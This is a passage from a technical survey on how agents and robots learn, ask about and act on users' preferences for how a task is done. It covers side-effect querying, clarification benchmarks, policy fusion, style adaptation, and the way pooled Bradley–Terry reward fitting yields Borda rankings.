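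The main limitation for execution preferences is that many leave no trace. A tidy kitchen doesn't show how fast Alice likes her coffee delivered. A snapshot of a body in mid-movement is more informative. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaces the exact calculation with neural networks that simulate backwards from what the agent observes. In a physics simulator, this method could use a single snapshot to imitate some skills, such as a pose held by a simulated cheetah.

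### Asking permission for side effects

A robot that breaks a vase because it guessed wrong about what the user allows can't undo the damage. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, therefore don't let the robot guess. The robot divides the features of its surroundings into those it knows it may change, those it knows it may not, and those it doesn't know about. It doesn't change any in the last group until the user says it may.

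In their example, the user asks a robot to turn off a switch on the far side of a building as quickly as is safe. The robot knows it may move itself and flip the switch. It doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, move any of three boxes (which might contain something fragile) or change any of three doors. Four routes matter, from fastest to slowest:

| Route | What it would change |
|---|---|
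| 1 | Dirties the carpet |
| 2 | Moves box 1 and opens door 2 |
| 3 | Moves box 2 and opens door 2 |
| 4 | Goes around the boxes and opens door 2 |

The robot first works out which features are worth asking about. It plans as if everything were allowed and gets route 1, so the carpet matters. It then plans as if the carpet were forbidden and gets route 2, which adds box 1 and door 2. Forbidding box 1 as well gives route 3, which adds box 2, and forbidding both boxes gives route 4. No combination of permissions would make it worth moving box 3 or changing door 3, so the robot never asks about them. Zhang and colleagues proved that this search finds every feature that could matter. It also skips many combinations, here 11 of the 16 sets of the four relevant features.

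#### Choosing what to ask about

Even four features may be too many to ask about. In Zhang and colleagues' main setting, the robot can interrupt the user only once, with a question about a limited number of features, such as "Is it okay if I move Box 1 or Box 2?" It uses minimax regret, the rule Regan and Boutilier used for policies, to pick the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret here is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different question.

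A small example, based on one in Zhang and colleagues' slides, shows how this works. A robot may ask about two of three carpets:

- Crossing carpets 1 and 2 costs nothing.
- Crossing only carpet 1 costs 1.
- Crossing only carpet 3 costs 10.
- Avoiding all three costs 20.

The robot should ask about carpets 1 and 3. The worst that can happen then is that it doesn't learn that carpet 2 is allowed, a regret of 1. If it asks about carpets 1 and 2, which make up the best route, the user might forbid carpet 1 when they would have allowed carpet 3. The robot would then incur a penalty of 20 instead of 10, a regret of 10.

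In 1,500 tests on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, the method always found the question with the smallest worst-case regret, and did so much faster than checking every possible question. A quicker method that added one promising route at a time did about as well for very short questions but worse when many carpets were relevant.

In terms of the cost rule, Zhang and colleagues treat an unapproved side effect as infinitely bad, so the robot must ask first however confident it is. This is sensible for sealed boxes, but tiresome for an interior door that almost anyone would let a robot open. The method also doesn't weigh the burden of each question on the user. The designer decides how many features the robot may ask about, and the robot never considers how likely the user is to object. Evidence of the kind Shah and colleagues use could let the robot skip questions whose answers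 are already fairly clear.

Permissions can also be more complicated than yes or no. The user may not mind an open door as long as the robot closes it afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues extended their work to allow for this, the robot tended to ask about the carpet rather than about leaving the door open, because closing the door took only one extra step. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) studies a robot that has no safe route to begin with. The robot asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that there isn't one.

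### Inferring and asking on a phone

A phone contains far more evidence about its owner than a room does, but some details of a request won't be there. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell which details they can find on the phone and which they need to ask about. The benchmark has 130 underspecified tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps, owned by a fictional user called Jordan Avery. The agent receives a log of 3,051 past events, such as bank transfers and restaurant bookings, and can send questions to a language model that plays Jordan.

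Each missing detail is either *inferable* from the log or *ask-only*. For example, "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" leaves out the restaurant, the time and the number of people. The log shows which restaurant Jordan usually goes to, but only Jordan knows the time and how many people are coming. The simulated user answers only what the agent asks, so the agent has to notice what is missing.

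The best of the seven agents, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but made only 69.4% of the decisions that depended on the user correctly. It got 76.3% of these decisions right when it could infer the user's preference and 51.3% when it could learn the preference only by asking. It succeeded fully on 47.7% of tasks.

Ning and colleagues measured the agents' questions by recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of ask-only details that the agent asked about, and *precision* is the share of its requests that covered a new ask-only detail. Claude Opus 5 had a recall of 44.2% and a precision of 65.8%. The other agents' recall ranged from 10.6% to 25.7%, and their precision from 60.4% to 77.1%. So the agents asked far too little, and about a quarter to two-fifths of their requests were unnecessary. Their questions were almost always clearly worded.

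#### Making agents ask

The researchers then had two agents go through the request and the log before starting and ask about anything they couldn't settle.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | With clarification phase | Qwen3.8-27B | With clarification phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully successful | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Ask-only decisions correct | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
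| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Questions sent per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

Both agents succeeded more often, but their precision fell. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious a failure is compared with the burden of extra questions. Claude Sonnet 5 asked 1.13 more questions per task and succeeded on an additional 14.6% of tasks, or about eight extra questions per additional success. That is worthwhile if a failure means a missed flight, but not if it means the wrong brand of milk. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between these failures, since any wrong decision makes a task a failure.

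#### Why the agents didn't ask

Some agents never noticed they had a decision to make. One was asked to book a round trip "for a few days coming up" and accepted the dates the booking app had filled in. Others noticed but guessed anyway. Asked to order a ride for Jordan "with friends", one agent assumed at most four people, and the car was one seat too small. In its written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking and then found reasons not to. More reasoning may not help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that several models asked less when their reasoning effort was increased.

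More history didn't help with this problem either. Giving Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant events raised its score on inferable decisions from 35% to 63%, and the full log didn't raise it any higher. But its recall fell from 33.6% with less history to 21.2% with the full log, possibly because a long record of someone's habits makes a guess look better supported than it is. Agents did ask more than twice as often when Jordan's usual choice was unavailable, so they were more likely to ask about an obvious obstacle than about a missing detail.

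Many of the benchmark's decisions, such as the restaurant and the party size, are closer to the task itself than to how it is done, although an agent faces the same problem when deciding whether to check with Jordan before paying. The benchmark also makes the choice between inferring and asking unusually clear-cut, because where the log gave weak or mixed evidence for an inferable detail, the researchers edited it until the preference was clear. The cost rule matters most in mixed cases, such as when a user has chosen the aisle seat in seven of the last ten bookings.

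### Inferring a preference and acting on it

An agent that can't ask the user has to rely on what it can infer. *AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) gave web agents 480 tasks on a shopping site, a discussion forum and a map. A task might be to find out how long it takes to get from one place to another, where the right answer depends on whether the user drives or cycles. The agent has to infer this from recordings of the user's past sessions, which a language model produced by acting out ten personas with twelve preferences each.

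One method searches for the two past sessions most relevant to the new task, has a small language model summarise the preference they show, and gives the summary to the agent. With this method, the best agent, built on Gemini-3-Pro, succeeded on 15.6% of tasks, compared with 7.7% with no history and 82.9% when the researchers gave it the preference directly. When it received another user's sessions, it did no better than with no history, so the improvement came from using the right user's history.

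Two people who watched 60 of the sessions identified the preference 85.8% of the time, so the sessions usually contained enough information to infer it. The search found a session showing a relevant preference for 71.9% of tasks, yet only 22.5% to 29.8% of the agents' attempts were consistent with the user's preference. Most failures therefore came after the search had found a relevant session. For example, agents confused a habit of filtering products with a habit of sorting them. Tasks that depended on two preferences were much harder, and Gemini-3-Pro's success rate fell from 22.9% to 8.3%.

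Even when its behaviour matched the user's preference, Gemini-3-Pro completed the task only 47.4% of the time. Agents clicked on the wrong things, repeated the same steps or failed to stop when they had finished. Shin and colleagues rightly conclude that inferring the preference is necessary but not enough. But these errors can't fully explain the failures, because the same model succeeded far more often when it was told the preference outright. The inferred summaries may have been too vague or incomplete to act on. The consistency measure is also based on the agent's actions, so an agent that inferred the right preference but failed before using it could be counted as having inferred the wrong one.

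An agent that guesses a preference correctly less than a third of the time should ask even when a mistake would be only twice as bad as asking. But it will do this only if it can accurately estimate how often its guesses are wrong.

### Do the questions reduce uncertainty?

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents believed and how sure they were as a conversation went on. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters. Here, it can't see what the user wants.

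A simulated user starts with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy", when the actual goal is to buy a particular toy excavator. Real users may not have a particular toy in mind yet. The agent can ask questions for up to 15 turns and decides when to stop. After each turn, in a separate conversation, it ranks 15 candidate tasks, one of which is correct. Some models also gave confidence scores, which the researchers used to calculate entropy from 0 (complete certainty) to 1 (all candidates seem equally likely).

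The drop in entropy over the conversation measures how much uncertainty the agent resolved. Models in the GPT-5.4 family usually stopped within about two turns, and in the shopping tasks their uncertainty hardly changed. Qwen3.5 models talked for six to eight turns and reduced entropy by up to 0.29. A drop of 0.29 from complete uncertainty is like narrowing 15 equally likely candidates to about seven.

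Across 14 models, the agents picked the right task on average 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Dai and colleagues ran the models with little or no reasoning. Several of these models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, have newer versions in iPrefBench.

Fifty people also took the agent's role in an easier version of the shopping task, in which the user's first request was more specific. They found the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the typical one. Because the test used only five products, people's lead over the best model could be due to chance. In a more informative follow-up, the researchers gave the models the conversations that people had conducted, and the typical model's accuracy rose to 49.5%. The models could interpret good answers but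 hadn't asked the questions needed to get them.

#### Being sure and being right

Entropy also falls when an agent becomes sure of the wrong thing, so lower entropy doesn't mean that the agent has understood the user. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with rewards for ranking the right task highly and keeping the conversation short. Its accuracy on vague shopping requests rose from 15.2% to 23.6%, even though its entropy fell by only 0.15 over a conversation, compared with 0.29 before training. The share of conversations that it ended confident but wrong fell from 53.0% to 18.8%.

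To decide whether to ask by comparing the expected loss from a mistake with the burden of a question, an agent needs a good estimate of its own accuracy. Before training, the model was right in about 17% of the conversations it ended with relatively high confidence. After training, it was right in about 47%. If a mistake is 10 times as bad as asking a question, acting on that confidence still has an expected loss about five times that of asking. The trained model should therefore keep asking, provided its next question is good enough to get a useful answer.

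## How is a preference built into an agent that can already do the task?

Suppose a driving agent has learned to move quickly through traffic without crashing, and its owner would like it to keep to the third lane. *Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction* (Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana, 2024) gives two reasons not to retrain the agent from scratch with a new reward function that includes the lane. The new reward function is usually unavailable, and *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and error, takes so many attempts that repeating it can be impractical.

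In Liu, Fu and colleagues' *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (2025), agents needed 5 million steps of practice to learn to move a simulated body and another 1 million to adopt a particular style. Agents that learned both from scratch matched the target style's score less closely in all 12 tests after 1 million steps, and in 10 of the 12 after 6 million. For 100 users, adapting one trained agent would take 105 million steps in total, compared with 600 million for training a new agent for each user.

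### Combining two policies

Palattuparambil and colleagues leave the trained policy unchanged and infer a second policy from the user's preference. They reuse the trajectories saved from the agent's original training, so the agent doesn't have to practise again. Each trajectory gets a score for how well it fits the preference. A neural network then learns to predict these scores step by step, which gives an estimate of how much each action contributes.

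The task policy already has similar estimates for the task reward. The program converts each set of estimates into probabilities:

P(action) ∝ exp(estimated value / T)

T is the *temperature*. At a low temperature the best action gets nearly all the probability, and at a high one all actions become about equally likely. The program then combines the two policies:

combined P(action) = √(task P × preference P) / Z

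Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the task policy gives a probability of 0.7 to staying in the lane and 0.3 to changing lanes, and the preference policy gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The square roots are √(0.7 × 0.2) = 0.374 and √(0.3 × 0.8) = 0.490. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.43 and 0.57, so the agent is now more likely to change lanes than to stay.

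The square root keeps the agent's policy unchanged when the user already likes what it does. If both policies are (0.7, 0.3), so is the combination, whereas multiplying them without the root would give (0.84, 0.16). An average would also leave the policy unchanged in this case, but it gives too much weight to actions that one policy almost rules out. If changing lanes would cause a crash, the task policy might give that action a probability of 0.01 while the preference policy gives it 0.95. The average is 0.48, and the square-root rule gives 0.30.

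In the experiments, however, the agent always took the most probable action. Taking a square root never changes which action is most probable, so a plain product would have produced the same behaviour. The root matters only for an agent that picks actions at random according to their probabilities.

#### Why a fixed mix can abandon the task

Suppose an agent has to reach a target, and the user would like it to pass through a certain area on the way. The preference policy encodes only that the area is good, so it still favors the area after the agent has been there. With a fixed mix, the agent may keep returning to the area and never reach the target.

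Palattuparambil and colleagues therefore change the preference policy's temperature as the agent goes along:

T = max(T_min, T_max / (1 + exp(−(g − η))))

Here g is a running total of how much better the agent's actions have suited the preference than the average available action, and η is a threshold. When g rises above η, the temperature goes up and the preference policy loses influence, which it regains when g falls below η.

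With the settings for this task (T_min = 1, T_max = 10, η = 0), the temperature is 1 when g is −3 and about 9.5 when g is 3. If the preference policy in the lane example gives (0.2, 0.8) at a temperature of 1, it gives about (0.46, 0.54) at 9.5. The combination is then (0.59, 0.41), so the agent again favours the task policy's choice.

| | Steps in the preferred area, out of 20 | Reached the target |
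|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 0.1 | 100% |
| Preference policy alone | 6.5 | 1% |
| Fixed mix | 3.8 | 60% |
| Changing temperature | 1.5 | 100% |

In a driving simulator, the task policy alone spent about 11 of 50 steps in the preferred lane and had a driving score of 40.3. The combined policy spent 25 to 30 steps there, depending on η, and scored between 38.8 and 40.0. When the preference was to avoid a lane, time in that lane fell from 10.6 steps to less than 0.4. In the video game Pong, the paddle's time in a preferred area rose from 8% to 56%, while the score fell from 0.57 to 0.48.

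The rule treats a preference as something the user can have enough of. This suits a wish to visit a place once, but someone who wants coffee kept away from a laptop wants that for the whole trip. The settings have to compensate for this mismatch, and the researchers chose them by trial and error. In a driving test that combined a preferred lane with an unwanted one, raising one setting, T_max, from 10 to 35 increased the time in the unwanted lane from 2.0 to 5.3 steps.

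In these experiments, a program rather than a person scored 2,000 trajectories by counting how often each one met the preference, and it made no mistakes. Although the method requires little of the agent, a person would need almost 17 hours to score that many trajectories at half a minute each. Palattuparambil and colleagues report that performance drops with fewer scored trajectories, and they expect real people to tire and score less consistently.

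### Learning a player's style from ten games

Liu and colleagues need much less from the user. They adapt game-playing agents to a style recorded in ten episodes of play. In their example of different styles, a beginner carefully avoids pits, a speedrunner heads straight for the finish and an achievement hunter stops to collect stars.

A reward model is first trained to tell the player from the agent by comparing short clips of each and scoring the player's clip higher, using the same formula as for preference queries. The player never chooses between clips, so the method assumes that whatever the player did is what the player prefers. That is doubtful for a beginner who slid into a pit by accident, and an agent that copied the slide would be a poor assistant, though it might make a natural opponent.

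Training the agent on the new reward model alone can make it forget the task. In one test with a simulated running body, the agent unlearned how to run, and its score in the original environment fell from 103 to about zero, although the style it was supposed to learn scored 105. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the sudden change of goal and make two corrections.

The first is *calibration*. The program scores the agent's current actions, then subtracts the score the original agent's actions would have received in the same situations. If both score 6, the reward is 0, because the agent already behaved that way. If the new actions score 6 and the old ones would have scored 1, the reward is 5. Training therefore concentrates on what the agent hasn't learned yet.

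The second is a gradual switch between rewards:

reward = (1 − α) × original reward + α × calibrated reward

α rises from 0 to 1 during training. A quarter of the way through, the original reward still has a weight of 75%. With both corrections, the running agent's score ended within 1 point of the target style's.

The researchers tested four styles on each of three simulated bodies and ranked nine agents by how closely they matched each style. Their method came first in 10 of the 12 tests. Most of the benefit seems to come from the gradual switch, because the method never ranked above third without it but still came first or second in 8 tests without calibration.

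The "human players" in these tests were other trained agents with different reward weights. One style gave no weight to moving forward and scored 2 instead of 103 on the running body. Matching that style means giving up most of the original task, so it isn't an execution preference in the usual sense. For the Atari games, the researchers sorted a public dataset of recorded play into clusters and treated each cluster as a style. In one Space Invaders style, the player shot mainly at the second and fourth columns of invaders, and in another, at those on the left. These styles are closer to preferences about how to play, though nobody was asked whether they wanted an agent to play that way.

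### Turning "more gently than before" into a movement

When a user asks a robot to wipe a table more gently, *TacStyle* (Robledo et al.) uses a language model to choose a point on a learned scale of styles.

A neural network called the *style encoder* compresses each demonstration into a single number, z. The policy receives z along with the situation and learns to reproduce the demonstrated movements, which it can't do well unless z reflects the style.

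This alone doesn't make the scale easy to use, since medium pressure could end up right next to firm. Robledo and colleagues therefore add a penalty to training that pushes the distances on the scale to match the differences in movement:

|z₁ − z₂| ≈ β × difference between trajectories 1 and 2

Here β is a learned constant that converts one kind of distance into the other. If the robot wipes at five evenly spaced heights, those heights should end up at about 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

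The user's request then goes to a language model, GPT-4o mini, along with the current z and descriptions of the two ends of the scale. Robledo and colleagues instruct the model to move z by 10–20% of the range for a slight change and 30–40% for a large one. If z is 0.6 and 1 is the firmest wipe, "a bit more gently" might lower it to 0.45. The researchers therefore decide roughly how much "a bit" is, although the user can repeat the request.

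#### Fewer labels and repeated requests

The researchers trained the system on 30 demonstrations of a simulated arm wiping a table, and on 15 of a physical arm helping a person fold a T-shirt loosely or tightly. Only the two extreme styles needed descriptions. The comparison policies received the language directly, without a scale.

TacStyle came closest to the requested style in both tasks, including for styles between those in the demonstrations. The comparison policies did about as well only when every demonstration had a description, and they did worst when only the extremes had descriptions. The proportional spacing made little difference to wiping but improved folding substantially.

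The difference was clearer with relative requests. When asked five times in a row for a slightly looser fold, starting from the tightest, TacStyle loosened the fold each time. The comparison policies soon settled on one tightness, whether the request was for looser or tighter folds. Their language encoder represented the two requests almost identically, and giving the policies the previous style didn't help.

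Both the scale and the accuracy test measure differences in the robot's position. A user may feel a small change in height as a large change in pressure, so equal steps on the scale might not feel equal. The scale also has only one dimension, so it can't represent "wipe firmly but slowly". Another language model wrote all the requests, and no users judged the results.

### Can a general-purpose robot just be told?

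Vision-language-action models already accept written instructions, so the simplest approach would be to add the preference to the instruction. Li and colleagues tested this on LIBERO-PeRM, their benchmark of simulated household tasks. They prompted six models, none of them trained on these preferences, with the task and the preference in separate fields.

The satisfaction scores are averages of the benchmark's four levels (0, ¼, ¾ and 1), with failed attempts counted as 0. For measurable qualities such as speed, the researchers sorted the raw measurements into these levels using statistics and human inspection. A score of 25% therefore doesn't mean the robot respected a quarter of the requests.

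| Model | Completed with no preference | Motion: completed | Motion: satisfaction | Skill: completed | Skill: satisfaction | Profile: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 97.5% | 24.4% | 100.0% | 25.0% | 19.1% |
| π0-fast | 86.9% | 80.0% | 27.6% | 73.1% | 18.3% | 17.7% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3% | 90.0% | 20.7% | 76.9% | 11.5% | 9.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2% | 70.0% | 7.3% | 64.1% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
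| UniVLA | 80.8% | 90.0% | 10.2% | 71.8% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 60.0% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

π0.5, the strongest model overall, completed 97.5% of attempts with a motion preference and scored 24.4% on satisfaction. A quarter of 97.5 is 24.4, so its completed attempts scored ¼ on average, and the same is true of its attempts with a skill preference. The likeliest explanation is that π0.5 moved as it always does and that its ordinary movements usually earn ¼. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that it completed the tasks while ignoring the preferences.

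None of the six models is the newest of its kind. *π0.7* (2026) describes a successor to π0.5 whose training prompts cover how to do a task as well as what to do. That successor might do better on this test.

#### Training on the preferences

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 in three ways on demonstrations of the preferences. *Preference-only* training used just these demonstrations. *Mixed* training combined them with ordinary demonstrations that had no preference. *Sequential* training used the ordinary demonstrations first, then the preference ones. Every row of the table except the first shows satisfaction scores. The last column shows the preference-only model's results on the same tasks and preferences with the objects in a new arrangement.

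| | Preference-only | Mixed | Sequential | Preference-only, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | not reported | 91.0% | 52.3% | not reported |
| Motion | 85.4% | 66.1% | 67.4% | 43.4% |
| Skill | 76.7% | 89.3% | 72.1% | 26.9% |
| Profile | 85.2% | 91.3% | 81.0% | 20.6% |
| Preference within the request | 42.6% | 70.1% | 68.3% | not reported |

Preference-only training raised satisfaction on motion preferences from 24.4% to 85.4%, with similar gains for the other two kinds. So π0.5 can learn these behaviours, but it had lacked training that connected them to the words.

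Sequential training damaged the robot's ordinary abilities, and the robot completed only about half of the tasks that came without a preference. Mixed training avoided this. It was also much better than preference-only training when the request merely implied the preference or mentioned it in passing. But it did worse on motion preferences, mainly because the robot completed only 66.9% of those tasks, compared with 90.0% after preference-only training. Li and colleagues rightly don't call either one better overall. They trained each version only once and repeated just the tests, so small differences could be due to chance in training.

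Moving the objects undid most of the gain. Satisfaction across all the preferences fell from 82.5% to 28.4%, and the robot completed only 37.5% of the tasks, so most of the problem was with doing the task at all. This fragility isn't specific to preferences. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LIBERO-Plus* that success rates above 95% on robot benchmarks may hide a basic lack of robustness. Without a test of the same model in new layouts with no preference, it is hard to say how much the preferences added to the difficulty.

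With the total fixed at 2,250 demonstrations, training on five layouts worked better than training on two with more demonstrations of each. Adding ordinary demonstrations from the same layouts also helped, probably because the robot could then learn which movements belonged to the preference and which to the scene. Handling a change in both the task and the layout remained difficult even with more data.

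#### Combining, separating and conflicting preferences

A household robot will often have to respect two preferences at once. After training on preferences A and B separately, the robot completed the task and satisfied both in 25.0% of attempts. Separating the preferences was harder. After training on A alone and on A and B together, the robot completed 37.5% of the tasks that required B alone, but scored zero for preference satisfaction. It had apparently learned "A and B" as a single behaviour and couldn't follow B separately.

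When two preferences were incompatible, the researchers counted only the one the robot satisfied better. Even so, satisfaction was 47.8%, compared with 63.4% on the training conditions, and the robot didn't consistently favor either preference. When a preference conflicted with the task itself, the robot followed the task in 33.3% of attempts, followed the preference in 29.2% and did neither in 37.5%. The benchmark doesn't test whether the robot notices the conflict or asks the user about it.

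All of this was done in simulation, with preferences the researchers had defined in advance and demonstrations from an automated pipeline. Adding another preference takes about 20 minutes of human work for five tasks, if a program can check whether the robot respects it. Training is much more demanding, at about 45,000 steps on eight graphics processors for every 4,000 demonstrations. That is reasonable for a manufacturer preparing a list of common preferences, but not for a single household with an unusual preference.

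### Keeping a preference when the robot learns a new task

Suppose a robot has learned to grasp objects high or low on request, and its owner then trains it to handle a new object. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that this training can remove the robot's ability to respond to the request. The demonstrations of the new task include both kinds of grasp but aren't labeled high or low, so the robot learns to ignore the request.

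One solution is to train the model on the original tasks both to carry out a stated preference and to recognise which preference a demonstration shows. The program then freezes the recogniser, uses it to label the new demonstrations, and fine-tunes the policy with those labels. In simulation, the recogniser identified the preference correctly in 96.4% of the demonstrations.

The next table shows two of the five preferences tested: where to put an object down and how high to grasp it. Each has only two options, so a robot that ignores the request should score about 50%.

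| | Completed: placement | Completed: grasp | Followed: placement | Followed: grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the new task | 67% | 85% | 80% | 88% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 69% | 95% | 52% | 50% |
| After fine-tuning with its own labels | 86% | 95% | 83% | 90% |
| After fine-tuning with correct labels | 84% | 98% | 98% | 96% |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed almost all of the robot's control over the preference, and this loss did not show up in the measure of task success. On a physical arm, the new method followed the request in 37 of 40 trials, while a version trained without labels on the new task did so in 21 of 40. In one of these tests, the arm had learned how widely to pass an obstacle when picking things up and had to apply that preference when pushing a bowl.

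The method also followed two preferences at once in 93.8% of simulated attempts. Li and colleagues' much lower figure is consistent with this, because here the training included every combination. Needing fewer labels saves little work in these experiments, since a person could mark 100 demonstrations as "high" or "low" quite quickly. It would matter more for a robot with many tasks and preferences.

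### Movements the robot never makes

Some systems leave the trained policy unchanged and guide its choices as it runs. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) argues that retraining for every deployment defeats the purpose of a reusable policy. Its method guides the policy's candidate trajectories and selects among them by a strict order of priorities. This complied with preferences better than tuned weighted sums did. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) learns from a person taking over from the robot. It compares the person's actions with what the robot would have done from the same starting point, and uses the difference to guide later movements.

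This kind of steering is limited if the policy never proposes what the user wants. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) makes this objection and argues that real steering must go beyond the policy's usual range of actions.

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, get there in small steps. The robot makes a batch of attempts, and the user picks the ones closest to what they want. The program trains one version of the policy on the chosen attempts and another on all the successful ones so far, then exaggerates the difference between them:

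new probability ∝ general probability × (preferred probability / general probability)^w

The number w sets the strength of the exaggeration. Suppose high lifts make up 10% of the general behaviour and 20% of the chosen attempts. With w = 2, their share rises to 36% in the next round. The next batch should include some even higher lifts for the user to pick.

On a physical arm, three rounds totalling 150 attempts raised the height at which π0.5 carried a cube from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres. Five rounds totalling another 150 attempts cut the task time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. The robot still succeeded in more than 90% of attempts in most rounds. However, π0.5 first needed 100 ordinary demonstrations because it couldn't do the task on this arm at all.

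These preferences were simple and measurable, such as higher or faster, so it is unclear how well the method would work for someone whose choices are less consistent. In simulation, pushing the behaviour as far as it would go reduced task success by 20–30%. About half of the change in behaviour came in the early rounds, when success mostly stayed above 90%, so a user who wants a somewhat faster robot could stop after those rounds.

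## What goes wrong when one reward is fitted to users who disagree?

A company that sells coffee robots might ask thousands of customers to compare pairs of deliveries, then pool the answers. Each record shows the two trajectories and which one the customer preferred, but often not who the customer was. The company then fits a single reward function with the Bradley–Terry model, as if one slightly inconsistent customer had given every answer. Chatbot developers do much the same in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's comparisons.

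*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences an answer but is missing from the data. When customers want different things, the most important hidden context is which customer gave each answer.

### Three ways to deliver a coffee

Suppose the robot can deliver coffee in three ways: quickly past the laptop (A), slowly and well away from it (B), or something in between (M). The table shows how much two groups of customers value each one, from 0 to 1.

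| | Worth to 60% of users | Worth to 40% of users | Average worth | Summed win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| M | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.8 |

Assume for now that everyone always picks the manner they value more. Then A beats M in 60% of answers and B in 60%, for a total of 1.2. M beats A in 40% and B in 60%, for a total of 1.0. B beats A in 40% and M in 40%, for a total of 0.8.

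Everyone values M at 0.9, and it has the highest average value. But A has the highest win rate, even though it is worth nothing to 40% of users. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their win rates, a ranking called the *Borda count*. A robot that maximises this reward will therefore deliver coffee in manner A.

### Why the fitted reward follows the win rates

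The theorem assumes unlimited answers about pairs drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes that the reward function can give each option any score, independently of the others, and that a best fit exists. If one option won every comparison, its best-fitting score would be infinite, but a small penalty on large scores prevents this.

The proof relies on what happens when the fit can't be improved any further. If the model predicted too few wins for A, raising A's score would improve the fit, and if it predicted too many, lowering the score would. So at the best fit (leaving out the penalty), the predicted wins match the actual ones:

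predicted P(A over M) + predicted P(A over B) = 1.2

The same holds for M and B. The scores that satisfy all three conditions are about 0.27 for A, 0 for M and −0.27 for B. They predict that A beats M 57% of the time and beats B 63% of the time. Both figures should be 60%, although they add up to the correct total of 120%.

Every option is compared with the same set of options, if we count a comparison with itself as a tie. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore predicts more wins for an option with a higher score. Predicted and actual wins match, so the option with the higher score also has the higher Borda count.

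*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of voting theory applied to AI training, traces the matching of predicted and actual wins back to Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. Zermelo assumed that a single set of scores had generated the results. No such set exists when users disagree, so fitting one reward amounts to holding a vote among them, although nobody chose to hold one.

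The fitted reward can also differ from a majority vote. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, 60% of people value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For option B, 90% value it at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values option C at 2. A has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But A's win rates against the other two options add up to 1.2, while B's add up to 1.3 because 90% of people prefer B to C. The fitted reward ranks options by these totals, so it puts B first, against both the majority and the average.

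### How the choice of comparisons changes the winner

Suppose the company adds a manner N to the coffee survey. N is a slightly worse copy of M, worth 0.85 to everyone. A beats N for 60% of users, so A's total rises to 1.8. M beats N for everyone, so M's total rises to 2.0. M now has the highest fitted reward, even though no user has changed their mind about A or M and N is nobody's favourite.

Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies are common in chatbot data, because language models tend to phrase the same answer in many ways. A robot that generates trajectories by repeating its usual behaviour could cause the same problem. One remedy is to give less weight to options that have many close neighbours, but someone has to decide how to measure closeness.

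The ranking can also depend on how often each option appears in the comparisons. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated how much different groups valued each answer to 1,519 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They then calculated the Borda ranking for different mixes of comparisons. Changing the mix could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. The comparisons were simulated, but the estimated values come from real disagreements.

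The assumption that each option can have any score also fails for most of the robots in earlier sections, because they score options with a weighted sum of features. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward fitted this way can rank one option below another even when every user prefers the first. A single set of weights has to explain all the comparisons, and the weights that fit most of them best may reverse one on which all users agree.

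### Why a better algorithm can't find the average

Suppose the company had different customers, who value the three manners like this:

| | Worth to 60% of users | Worth to 40% of users | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| M | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

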